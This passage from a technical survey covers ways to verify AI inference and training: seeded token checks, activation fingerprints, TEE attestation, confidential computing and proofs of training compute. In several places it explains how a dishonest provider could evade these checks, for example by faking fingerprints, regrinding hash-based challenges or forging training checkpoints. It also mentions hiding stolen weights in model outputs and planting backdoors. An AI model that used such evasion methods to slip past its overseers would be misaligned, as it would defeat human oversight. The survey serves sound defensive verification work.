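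Rounding mostly causes small gaps, while a different model causes more and larger ones. The checker caps extreme gaps, averages all the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs on various chips. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens match exactly. The method detects 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needs 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit storage of the model's intermediate results, because over 95% of tokens often still match after such small changes.

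Which runs an auditor accepts as honest affects what counts as cheating. For one mixture-of-experts model, honest runs using a common software library produced gaps about as large as those from 8-bit storage. Karvonen and colleagues left that library out of their main comparison, but another auditor might accept it and miss the 8-bit storage.

As with Sable, the provider must not be free to choose the seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies the same kind of check to intruders who might steal a model's weights by hiding them in its answers. A fixed seed makes this harder because it leaves few alternative tokens to hide data in.

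Customers can already check open models without a seed by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on several companies that host Llama 3.1 8B, but they haven't tested speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. A dishonest host could also evade the check by using the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

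### Fingerprints of the computation

*TopLoc* compares numbers from inside the model instead of tokens. For every 32 new tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. The provider encodes their positions and sizes as a polynomial with 128 coefficients of two bytes each. The coefficients and a two-byte modulus form a 258-byte fingerprint, or about 8 bytes per token. The checker recomputes the layer and tests whether its values are close enough to the recorded ones.

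TopLoc made no errors in its developers' tests, which covered swapped models, altered prompts and 16-bit arithmetic passed off as 32-bit. It also accepted all honest results across two types of GPU and three implementations of attention. However, the developers set its thresholds using error statistics from their own experiments. Their largest test included 8,000 honest replies, so TopLoc could still wrongly flag about 375 honest replies per million.

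TopLoc's margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic is small, and Karvonen and colleagues argue that its single threshold misses such changes in precision. Their fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, compresses the hidden values by random projection. It detects 4-bit quantisation from two tokens and needs 25 to 75% less data than existing methods.

Neither fingerprint shows that the large model generated the text. A provider could generate the reply with a small model, run the large model over it once and record valid fingerprints. Comparing tokens under a fixed seed would expose this, because the small model would often generate different tokens from the large one.

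### How many answers to check

Suppose a provider alters a fraction *f* of its answers and the auditor checks *k* answers at random. Each check misses the altered answers with probability 1 − *f*, so all *k* miss them with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

With *f* = 1% and *k* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. For a given number of checks, the result depends on how rarely the provider cheats and hardly at all on the size of the log, as long as the log is much larger than the sample. So 300 checks work about as well for a billion answers as for a million.

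| Altered answers, out of a billion | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100 million (10%) | 29 |
| 10 million (1%) | About 300 |
| 1 million (0.1%) | About 3,000 |
| 1,000 (one in a million) | About 3 million |
| 1 | 950 million |

Sampling works well against a host that substitutes a cheaper model, because the host must do this often to save much money. It is nearly useless when a single altered answer matters, for example if an intruder inserts a security flaw into one customer's code. If one answer in a billion is altered, 300 checks have a 1 in 3.3 million chance of finding it. Customers could request checks of their most important answers, but they would have to know which ones an attacker might target.

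The formula also requires every check to give the right result. If 1% of answers are altered, a sample of 300 contains three altered answers on average. A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers would flag about three more, so the auditor can't treat one failed check as proof of cheating.

### Checking part of the computation

Customers can't rerun a closed model because they don't have its weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called AFTUNE that reruns parts of the model on the provider's premises. It divides the model into blocks of consecutive layers. For each answer, the provider hashes the values that pass between blocks and sends the hashes to the customer. The customer later picks a block, and a trusted execution environment recomputes it and reports only whether the results match. The environment never has to hold the whole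 model, and 16 gigabytes of memory were enough for the tests.

On models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, recording these values slowed inference by 4 to 15%. Each request needed about 1 to 4 megabytes of storage and took 6 to 27 seconds to verify.

The tolerance is also a weakness here. Jin and colleagues found that in 16-bit arithmetic, an attacker could change an answer by shifting the intermediate values by no more than ordinary rounding does. Finding such a shift while the customer waits would be hard, but they don't consider that a guarantee, so they recommend at least 32-bit arithmetic. Moving to 32 bits doubles the memory that a 16-bit model needs for its weights. The overhead figures appear to come from their default 16-bit setting, so a secure version would probably be slower.

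*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) checks even less of the computation. The provider uses a Merkle tree to commit to the value of every neuron. The verifier picks one output neuron and recomputes its value from the neurons that feed into it, then picks one of those at random and repeats this until it reaches the input. Checking isolated neurons didn't work well because the differences between two models tended to show up only in late layers.

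With Anchuri and colleagues' protocol, producing the evidence takes milliseconds, while the cryptographic proofs they compared it with take minutes. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the protocol always detected a model that behaved very differently. But if a provider runs the right language model and then tampers with the output, the chance of detection can be very low, a problem they leave open. The protocol also reveals some of the model's weights and internal values.

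*Seal, Then Sample* replaces recomputation with cryptographic proofs of randomly chosen parts. In its largest test, the prover divided Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks, committed to the values between them and proved five: the first, the last and three at random. The proof took 1,259 seconds to produce and 46 seconds to check.

If one of the 161 middle chunks is false, an audit has a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of catching it. It would take 37 independent audits of the same fault to have a 50% chance of catching it, and 160 to have a 95% chance. If the provider introduced such a fault in only 1% of its answers, an auditor would need about 16,000 audits for a 95% chance. The test also limited the prompt and reply to eight tokens combined. Sable fully proves much longer texts from a model nearly half the size in less time, though it uses a GPU instead of ordinary processors. Sampling chunks is therefore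 not obviously the better approach.

This work also shows why the random choice must come from outside the provider. Sable can derive its challenges from hashes because a false proof almost never passes, but here a false claim often does. If a hash selected the chunks, a provider could fabricate a value, see which chunks were selected and try again if they would expose the fabrication. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds for GPT-2. With the settings for the 70-billion-parameter model, the first attempt would succeed about 98% of the time. The auditor should therefore supply a fresh random number after the provider has committed, and must not accept a second commitment for the same request.

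### When two servers disagree

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a scheme in which two servers run the same request and the client needs only one of them to be honest. If the servers' answers differ, a referee can find out which is wrong without rerunning the whole model.

Suppose two servers have each committed to the results of 1,024 steps, and they agree on the prompt but not on the final answer. The referee asks both for the result of step 512. If the results match, the servers diverge in the second half; otherwise, they diverge in the first. Each question halves the range, so after ten questions the referee has found two neighbouring steps where the servers agree on the first result but not the second. It then computes the second step itself to see which server is wrong. A billion steps would take 30 questions.

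Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism use the same idea. They accept a result provisionally and give others time to rerun the computation and challenge it, so one honest challenger is enough to expose a false result.

For language models, the servers' arithmetic must match exactly. Otherwise rounding could make two honest servers disagree, and the referee would blame one of them for a harmless difference. A second server also has to rerun the answers, which roughly doubles the compute if it reruns all of them. With a closed model, the developer would have to trust whoever runs the second server, because that server needs the weights.

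### Weights, user data and missing entries

The main barrier for outside auditors is lack of access to the weights. A developer can check its own service, and anyone can check a service that hosts an open model, but outside checks of a closed model require either a trusted auditor inside the company or secure hardware like that used in AFTUNE.

The log is also sensitive because it contains customers' prompts and documents and the provider's hidden instructions. The checker needs all of this to repeat the computation. A provider that promises to delete conversations quickly has to select and check its samples before deleting them. It can publish hashes without revealing the text, but a checker can't rerun the model from hashes alone.

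Finally, the log must be complete, because an auditor can't sample an answer that the provider never recorded. At *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anjay Friedman of RAND led a discussion of how to log inputs and outputs securely and comprehensively. The provider could partly solve this problem by giving every customer a signed receipt showing that their answer is in the Merkle tree. Customers could then expose missing entries, but nobody outside would hold receipts for a company's internal use of a model or a government's secret use. Hardware could attest to the logging software, but this wouldn't help if the provider sent some requests to other machines.

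### Ratings

| Use | Adversary | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks of companies that host open models | A host that often substitutes a cheaper model | Partial | Works with standard software, but a host can behave well only at temperature zero |
| A developer's checks of its own service | Faults, or an intruder who alters many answers | Partial | Repeatable kernels are in production software, but outsiders can't see the results |
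| Outside audits of a closed frontier model | The provider | Research | AFTUNE's tests stop at 14 billion parameters, and no method ensures a complete log |
| Settling disputes between two servers | One dishonest server | Research | Needs exactly matching arithmetic and a second party with the weights |

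## Hardware attestation and confidential computing

Hardware attestation lets outsiders who can't rerun a closed model check the software on the server that runs it. A chip in the server measures the software as it loads and signs the measurement with a key that the server's owner can't read. The model runs at close to its normal speed and its weights stay secret, but outsiders have to trust the company that made the chip.

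A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents the hardware's owner from changing a program or reading its memory after a signed statement about the software is issued. Without this protection, the statement would be of little use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists three properties of a TEE: memory that even the operating system can't read, no debugging tools, and signed proof of which code is running.

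Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written programs, as MIRI, an AI research institute, explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Newer processors can protect an entire virtual machine, so ordinary programs can run inside it. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

### One start-up, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a cloud company's server without letting that company copy the weights. The developer stores the encrypted weights there and keeps the decryption key on a separate key server.

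1. At the factory, the chip maker fuses a private signing key into the chip. NVIDIA states that no software, firmware or host system can read this key in its Blackwell GPUs. The maker also certifies the matching public key, so that others can recognise a genuine chip.
2. When the server starts, a small piece of permanent code hashes the next piece of software before running it. That piece hashes the one after it, and so on through the firmware, the operating system and the inference program.
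3. The inference program creates a temporary pair of keys and asks the key server for a challenge, a random number that the key server has never used before.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, the challenge and the temporary public key.
5. A verifier checks the signature and the certificates, then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes of approved software.
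6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the program inside the TEE can decrypt it and unlock the weights.

On an AI server, both the processor and the GPU supply signed evidence. NVIDIA runs a verification service that checks the two together.

The measurements in step 2 usually go into a running hash. If *s*ᵢ is the *i*th piece of software and *H* is the hash function, the chip computes

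*m*ᵢ = *H*(*m*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*(*s*ᵢ)),

where ‖ means joining two strings. Each value depends on everything loaded before it. A malicious driver at stage 3 changes *m*₃ and all later values, and it can't restore the expected result without breaking the hash function.

Without the challenge, the cloud company could save a good report, load spying software and then send the old report again. It could also forward a report from an uncompromised machine and collect the decryption key for itself if there were no temporary key.

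Many devices also have secure boot, which runs only software the maker has signed. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, points out that secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite. Attestation needs a secret inside the chip, and anyone who extracts that secret can forge reports.

### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report is evidence that a genuine chip loaded the reported code and configuration, but not that the code is safe or correct. If the approved program copies every prompt to another server, its measurements will still match the reference values. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* states that the hardware does not protect against vulnerabilities in the application. The check also typically happens only once, at start-up, so an attacker who exploits a bug later may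 leave the measurements unchanged.

An outsider can't tell from a hash alone what a program does, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend making the source code available to everyone whose secrets the program handles. They also want a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file. Without one, whoever builds the program could add a back door that isn't in the source code they were shown.

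An attestation report may not identify the model. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the measured program is a general loader that works with many models, so two different models can run under the same measurement. To tie an answer to the model that evaluators tested, the loader would have to hash the weights and include that hash in the signed report. The customer's connection would also have to end inside the same trusted execution environment, or the provider could show a report from one machine and answer from another.

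With those additions, attestation would supply the independent evidence that Replicate's hashes lack.

### Systems in service

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out machines with some form of confidential computing. Intel and AMD have published source code for the main firmware behind TDX and SEV-SNP, so outsiders can inspect part of what they are trusting. NVIDIA added confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation and extended it in Blackwell. Customers can check signed reports from these GPUs against NVIDIA's reference values, but most of the GPU firmware is closed source.

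Apple, Google and Meta use confidential computing to run AI features that are too large for a phone. The phone automatically checks the server's attestation before it sends any data.

| System | Hardware | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute (2024) | Apple's own chips | The software image of every production release, a public log of releases, source code for some security components, and a research version that runs on a Mac |
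| Google's Private AI Compute (2025) | Google's AI chips and AMD processors | At launch, mainly a technical description and a review by the security company NCC Group |
| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp (2025) | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs | A design paper and a third party's log of software hashes; Meta also promised software images for researchers |

Apple gives outsiders the most to examine. Its phones won't send data to a server whose software isn't in the public log, so Apple would have to defeat that check to secretly install a special version. But Apple both designs the chips and runs the service, so a user who suspects Apple still depends on its signing keys. Meta has less control because AMD and NVIDIA hold the keys for its hardware. NCC Group judged that Google's design limits the exposure of user data unless Google as a whole organisation decides otherwise. The same caveat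 applies to any system whose operator also makes the hardware.

These systems mainly protect prompts. By checking the attestation, a phone can confirm that approved software will handle its data, but not that the software runs the same model that passed a safety test.

Similar products for businesses are newer. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, offers an encrypted version of its Model Vault service that is meant to hide customers' data from Cohere and the cloud operator. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes confidential virtual machines on Intel or AMD processors, with Intel Trust Authority as the verifier. Cohere calls the verifier independent, and it is independent of Cohere, but Intel is checking its own hardware when the server has an Intel processor.

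*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish its full serving software so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak data. Until Cohere publishes it, customers can check that the server is running an approved program but can't inspect the program.

Companies can also build such a service themselves. Google Cloud offers software that sets up an encrypted connection between a customer's application and an attested inference server, so only that server can read the prompt. Until recently, this was harder. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a private chat system that Stanford researchers built on an H100 GPU and an AMD processor. They found no ready-made code for protecting the whole route from laptop to GPU, so they had to write their own protocol.

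### Anthropic's design and what followed

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) proposes a design meant to protect both model weights and users' data. Because not all AI accelerators fully support confidential computing, the design relies on a small trusted loader that runs in a separate virtual machine next to the accelerator.

The loader decrypts incoming data, passes it to the accelerator and returns encrypted results. The rest of the inference server, which makes up most of the code and changes often, handles only encrypted data and treats the loader as if it were an accelerator. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build server has signed, and the build server signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it. A security chip measures the loader as it starts, and a key server releases the decryption keys if the measurements are right.

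This makes sense for software that changes every few weeks, because the engineers only have to secure a small part that rarely changes. But when an accelerator lacks confidential computing, data travel to it unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this approach "is not airtight". Anthropic would rely on its compute providers for physical security and the hypervisor. A second server also has to decrypt prompts to turn them into tokens. Anthropic considers that server's security equally important but leaves it out of the description.

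The location of the key server matters too:

- In the cloud provider's own key service, the keys are easy to manage, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could change the access rules and decrypt the weights.
- On the developer's own machine, the keys are safe from that attack, but the developer has to build a secure key server and check attestations correctly.
- Inside the TEE, the keys never leave protected memory. RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require this, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that it takes difficult engineering.

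A customer who distrusts Anthropic gains little if Anthropic controls both the key server and the list of approved programs. Anthropic is exploring ways for other parties to validate the code and run their own key servers. It has also considered having the loader run the model only on requests signed by a safety classifier, so that the hardware would enforce a safety rule as well as confidentiality.

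Anthropic described all this as early research and appears not to have announced a service based on it. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open system with the same high-level design for standard confidential hardware. Anthropic's own privacy offer, announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026), will instead keep data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Control over storage alone can't show what happens to a prompt while the model is processing it.

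In October 2026 Anthropic acquired Opaque, a confidential computing company that grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants to use the technology to secure AI agents' work. 三村's *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (2026) reports that Opaque is moving to close its own business. The purchase suggests that Anthropic is serious about confidential computing, but it isn't a deployment.

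### Speed

NVIDIA claims that inference with confidential computing runs at up to 98% of normal speed. Its benchmark used Qwen3.5, an open mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, on a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs and Intel TDX. Across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, throughput fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%, with an average loss of 3.9%. Only two of the 14 results reached 98% of normal throughput.

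Most of the loss comes from encrypting the traffic between the processor and the GPU. The processor must send each job securely, which takes extra time, so many small jobs lose more time than a few large ones. NVIDIA reduced the loss by changing two common software packages, for example to group more work into each job. The comparison left out an optional feature that can speed up communication between GPUs, so a provider that normally uses it might lose more than these figures suggest.

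Independent tests of an older chip, the H100, gave similar results. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured throughput losses of 4 to 8%, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. Confidential computing therefore seems to slow inference by a few per cent on hardware that supports it, a tiny overhead compared with that of cryptographic proof.

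### Can it protect the largest models?

NVIDIA offers frontier developers a reference design for running their latest models on customers' premises. This seems to conflict with the doubts in *AViD Workshop 2026* about using confidential computing for multi-terabyte models.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern models of different sizes. NVIDIA's Blackwell servers protect up to eight GPUs and encrypt the fast links between them. Eight of the newest Blackwell GPUs together have a little over 2 terabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model fits comfortably at 8 bits per parameter, but at 16 bits it leaves almost no room for the intermediate results of long conversations. A model of several terabytes doesn't fit. The model in NVIDIA's benchmark takes about 0.4 terabytes, so the published speeds don't cover the models that the workshop had in mind.

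In January 2026 NVIDIA announced that its Vera Rubin NVL72 system would extend confidential computing to a rack of 72 GPUs. The rack has about 20 terabytes of GPU memory, enough for a model of a few terabytes. If the protection works as announced, memory will no longer be the main obstacle, but there appear to be no independent tests of the protection yet.

Large services spread their work over many machines. One group may process the prompts while another generates the answers, and the intermediate results that pass between them can reveal what the customer wrote. Those connections also need encryption, and each machine has to verify that the others are running approved software, which for 16 machines means checks between 120 pairs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between accelerators out of their analysis, and under NVIDIA's design for confidential data centres, applications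 must secure their own network connections.

A shared key would avoid checking every pair, but it is a secret that has to outlive any one machine. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that this is awkward because machines in a large service constantly start and stop. In ordinary cloud software, a central control system vouches for each program that asks for a secret. A confidential service can't rely on that system, because the operator that the service is meant to exclude may control it.

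Developers who use several kinds of chip may also be unable to get attestation from all of them. An accelerator without its own signing key and encrypted memory can't attest to anything, and a developer can't add these features after manufacture. The developer can connect the accelerator to a protected processor, as in Anthropic's design, but the protection is weaker.

Reference values also need constant updating. NVIDIA's benchmark alone lists specific versions of the driver, the GPU's start-up firmware, the operating system and several libraries, and an update to any measured component changes its hash. If ten components each had three approved versions, there would be 59,049 valid combinations. Verifiers can avoid listing them all by using a log of the individual component hashes. They confirm that the log reproduces the signed running hash, then check each entry separately. Someone still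 has to add new versions promptly so that legitimate machines pass the check, and remove versions with known flaws so that an attacker can't install one and pass. Outsiders can confirm that the vendor approved a version of closed firmware, but they can't confirm what it does.

Attestation also depends on the chip maker's keys. The chip maker could certify a fake chip, and a government could order it to do so. A third-party verifier doesn't solve this, because every verifier relies on the chip maker's certificates. A developer that already trusts NVIDIA to build its hardware may accept this risk, but two rival governments probably won't if the chip maker is based in one of their countries.

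### Physical access

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated current confidential computing protections. This matters because the party a trusted execution environment (TEE) is supposed to keep out often owns the facility that houses the hardware, and so has the same physical access.

Intel and AMD place such physical attacks outside the stated scope of their designs. NVIDIA treats the cloud provider as untrusted, but its examples are software attacks, such as an administrator inspecting memory or copying disks. It also doesn't guarantee availability, since an operator can always switch a machine off. Read this way, the vendors' claims cover a curious or compromised administrator but not an owner who attacks the hardware in a laboratory.

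RAND's standard is stricter and calls for TEEs that protect against physical attacks for models that would be dangerous if stolen. Some hardware flaws are permanent once the chip has left the factory, so developers can't fix them with an update.

The proposed defences therefore surround the chip. *AViD Workshop 2026* discusses enclosures that prevent tampering or at least detect and record it. Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to use the physical properties of AI hardware to detect tampering. These measures would make a secret attack more expensive, but inspectors would benefit only if they examined the enclosures or their records. The workshop's organisers think attestation from inside a hostile government's data centre probably won't be enough on its own, and suggest adding outside measurements such as power use.

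### The Weight Custody Manifest

Physical access becomes a pressing problem when a developer lets customers run its model on their own machines. Opaque released the Weight Custody Manifest for this situation in September 2026, shortly before Anthropic bought the company. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Opaque's Imran Siddique gives the example of a company that wants an AI agent to search sensitive records on the company's own servers, while the model's developer wants to let only approved software use the weights.

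The manifest is a set of conditions that travels with the encrypted weights. Before the model can start, the customer's machine goes through the start-up exchange described above, with a key broker as the key server. The conditions determine whether the GPU, as well as the processor, has to supply evidence. The broker also checks that nobody has revoked the certificates.

The developer can also withdraw access later. The broker would then not release the key again, but a running machine may already hold decrypted weights in memory. For a withdrawal to take effect quickly, the approved software would have to renew its permission often and erase the weights when a renewal fails.

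Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the release as a developer preview with a specification, a Python toolkit and a public test suite. All 91 checks in the suite pass, but they use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the model's software in one ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The test results therefore show that the code follows the protocol's logic, but they don't show that any real machine is secure.

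Opaque reports going further in private tests, running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Microsoft and Google. A developer would have to repeat such a test on the hardware it plans to use. Even then, as Help Net Security notes, the broker can't distinguish a genuine chip from an attacker who has extracted that chip's key. A customer with enough time alone with the machine might try to extract the key.

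The manifest controls who can unlock a model. Opaque and several chip companies have proposed a separate format, called TRACE, for recording what the model's software does after that.

### Ratings

| Use | Adversary | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping phone users' prompts private in the cloud | A rogue employee or a remote intruder | Production-ready | Apple's system is in service, and outsiders can inspect the software of every release |
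| Protecting weights on a server with up to eight GPUs | A cloud administrator without physical access to the chips | Partial | The speed is good, but firmware is closed and the largest models don't fit |
| Showing customers which frontier model answered | The provider | Research | The parts exist, but no frontier developer appears to offer attested weights and answers |
| Protecting weights on a customer's own machines | A customer who may tamper with the hardware | Research | The Weight Custody Manifest is a preview, and physical attacks are outside the chip makers' scope |
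| Verifying AI use between rival states | A government with the chips in its own building | Research | Needs tamper detection, outside measurements and chips that both sides trust |

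## Evidence about training and the use of compute

Attestation can show which software a server has loaded, but not how a developer trained the model or what its other servers were doing. Some laws depend on these facts. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) points out that regulators have to rely on developers' own figures because they have no technical way to check them.

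A developer might want to prove any of these claims:

- It trained the model on certain data and no other data.
- It used no more than a stated amount of computation.
- It followed the declared steps, such as filtering the data or leaving out reinforcement learning.
- It carried out no training run that it hasn't declared.

The amount of computation is the easiest to estimate. In a dense model, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many operations. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives

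6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

An auditor can compare this with the hardware. Meta used 16,384 H100 GPUs. If each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, the run took about 67 days. A much longer run on the same chips would suggest that the developer had understated the model's size or the amount of training data.

But neither calculation reveals a run on other chips. A company with 100,000 such GPUs could declare this run and use the remaining 83,616 to train a second model of the same size in 13 days. Even a perfect proof about the declared run would not expose the second one. To rule out a second run, an inspector needs a complete list of the company's chips and an account of what each one was doing.

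### Rerunning parts of a training run

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the model processes a batch of data, the software computes how each weight should change to reduce the error, and a program called the optimiser updates the weights. To let a checker repeat these steps, a training transcript records the initial weights, the order of the data, the random seeds, the software settings and regular checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights and the optimiser's state.

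In proof-of-learning, the original scheme of this kind, a checker starts from one checkpoint, reruns the training steps that follow and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Rerunning ten segments of a 1,000-segment run adds about 1% to the compute. If a developer faked 100 of the 1,000 segments, a checker who reruns ten at random has a 65% chance of catching at least one, by the same sampling formula as for answers.

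The weakness is again the tolerance for rounding. Suppose the checker accepts any result within a distance δ of the next checkpoint. Someone who has stolen a model can pick random starting weights, draw a straight line from them to the stolen weights and record checkpoints along it, spaced slightly less than δ apart. If the transcript declares a tiny learning rate, rerunning a segment hardly moves the weights, so the result is within δ of the next checkpoint. Every segment then passes without any training having taken place. The forger can also choose data that push the weights in the right direction, in case a checker might find the tiny learning rate suspicious.

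One fix is to have the developer commit to the data, their order and the initial weights before training, and to each checkpoint as it appears. Akgül, Borg and colleagues favour this in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) because tests on a finished model can't reliably show whether it was trained on a particular record. They also describe later versions of proof-of-learning that account for developers' incentives to keep partial logs or pick convenient checkpoints.

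Another fix is to make training exactly repeatable, so the checker needs no tolerance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues did this for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s, which slowed training by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with 8,192.

Even a repaired transcript is useful only to a checker who is allowed to see the weights and the data. It also doesn't show that the data were harmless, since a developer can follow every declared step while training on a dataset that contains a hidden back door.

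### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training would keep the weights and data secret, but it has to cover the backward pass and the optimiser as well as the forward pass. In a comparison of earlier systems, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needed 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters.

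Fine-tuning is easier to prove when it uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains only some small added matrices. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps would occupy one GPU for almost three days, which a company might accept for an important fine-tuning job. But at the same ratio, proving a $100 million pre-training run would cost about $100 billion.

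Akgül and colleagues' system also enforces rules about data. The developer commits to a manifest that lists the sources, licences and preprocessing, and sets quotas for each kind of data. The proof covers the choice of examples as well as the updates, and it can hide which examples the developer used. Proving one step with 2,048 tokens takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. The system then folds these proofs into a certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes for the whole run, which anyone can check in under 0.2 seconds.

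This looks much faster than VeriLoRA, but Xia and colleagues list the size of the model as not reported, so the times can't be compared directly. The certificate also can't show that the manifest is true, so the training still passes if a developer labels a pirated book as licensed.

zkLLMPoT avoids the cost of proving every step by proving a result instead. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and the developer commits to the finished weights. Only then does the auditor reveal the test sequences, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer proves the score with a single forward pass, and the proof takes no longer for a long training run than for a short one.

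For 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They calculated these times by adding up benchmarks of separate operations on artificial data, with some parts estimated, and not from complete proofs of real models. The method suits a claim such as "fine-tuning made this model better at biomedical text". It provides no evidence about how the developer obtained the model, and a stolen copy would get the same score.

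### A blueprint for frontier pre-training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design in June 2026 for proving facts about the pre-training of a large dense model. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the initial weights and a private specification of the run, including the architecture, the optimiser and the order of arithmetic.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves that one full training step on them follows the specification.
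3. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. Separate devices on the network cables hash the traffic between servers, because the developer's own hashes could describe a computation that never took place.
4. Once the developer can no longer change these records, the auditor picks steps and values to check. The developer reruns the relevant operations and proves that the results match the specification, the hashes and the network record.
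5. Each proof adds the step's operations to a running total and fails if the total exceeds a limit that the developer declared in advance.

The auditor never sees the specification, so the architecture stays secret. The proofs also cover the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs actually performed, whereas Sable and FlashProve prove an integer version of the model. Sampling makes this practical. For a typical matrix product, checking 4,605 random entries will catch errors in 1% of them with near certainty.

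An earlier estimate put the overhead of proving frontier training at about 500,000 times the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add about 2 to 10% to the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B. Proving one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. A programme of 10,000 small checks and a few hundred larger ones would cost $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. The team expects a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips.

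Nobody has built the system, and these estimates depend on assumptions, some much weaker than others. The auditor's cost is fairly certain to be small. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been optimistic about proving speed, but even a tenfold error would raise the cost to only about 3% of the training budget.

The overhead during training is less certain. Most of the estimate comes from the test on eight GPUs, but frontier runs also split individual layers across chips, which then add up their partial results. In further tests, the best repeatable method of adding them reduced communication bandwidth by 64%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that this could add 6 to 10% to the time per step, though they expect most of the delay to overlap with other work. If it doesn't, the total overhead could approach 20%.

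The storage estimate of 81 terabytes for the last 100 steps counts only the weights. To check an update, the developer also needs the optimiser's state. With Adam, a common optimiser, storing that state would add about 3.2 terabytes per step, four times as much as the weights, unless the developer recomputes it from an occasional full checkpoint.

The largest technical risk is in proving the backward pass. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it in ordinary floating-point arithmetic for a full language model. The first target is a model with one million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B is 405,000 times as large. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle to this proof would force them to redesign the protocol.

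The design is also better at limiting compute than at excluding data. If a developer secretly trains on twice the declared data, seven random checks of the inputs have a 99% chance of exposing it. If only one step in 10,000 uses undeclared data, the auditor needs about 46,000 checks for the same chance. So little undeclared training wouldn't matter for a compute threshold, but it might be enough to plant a back door.

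Finally, the design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, both of which frontier developers increasingly rely on. It also doesn't cover training across several sites or traffic between GPUs in the same server. Thirty-six months therefore seems possible for a demonstration on a dense model, if most of the 13 open problems that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list can be solved, but it is too optimistic for verifying frontier models as companies now build them.

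### Power sensors, network taps and memory challenges

Physical measurements can cover chips that the developer left out of its records, provided the inspector knows where the chips are.

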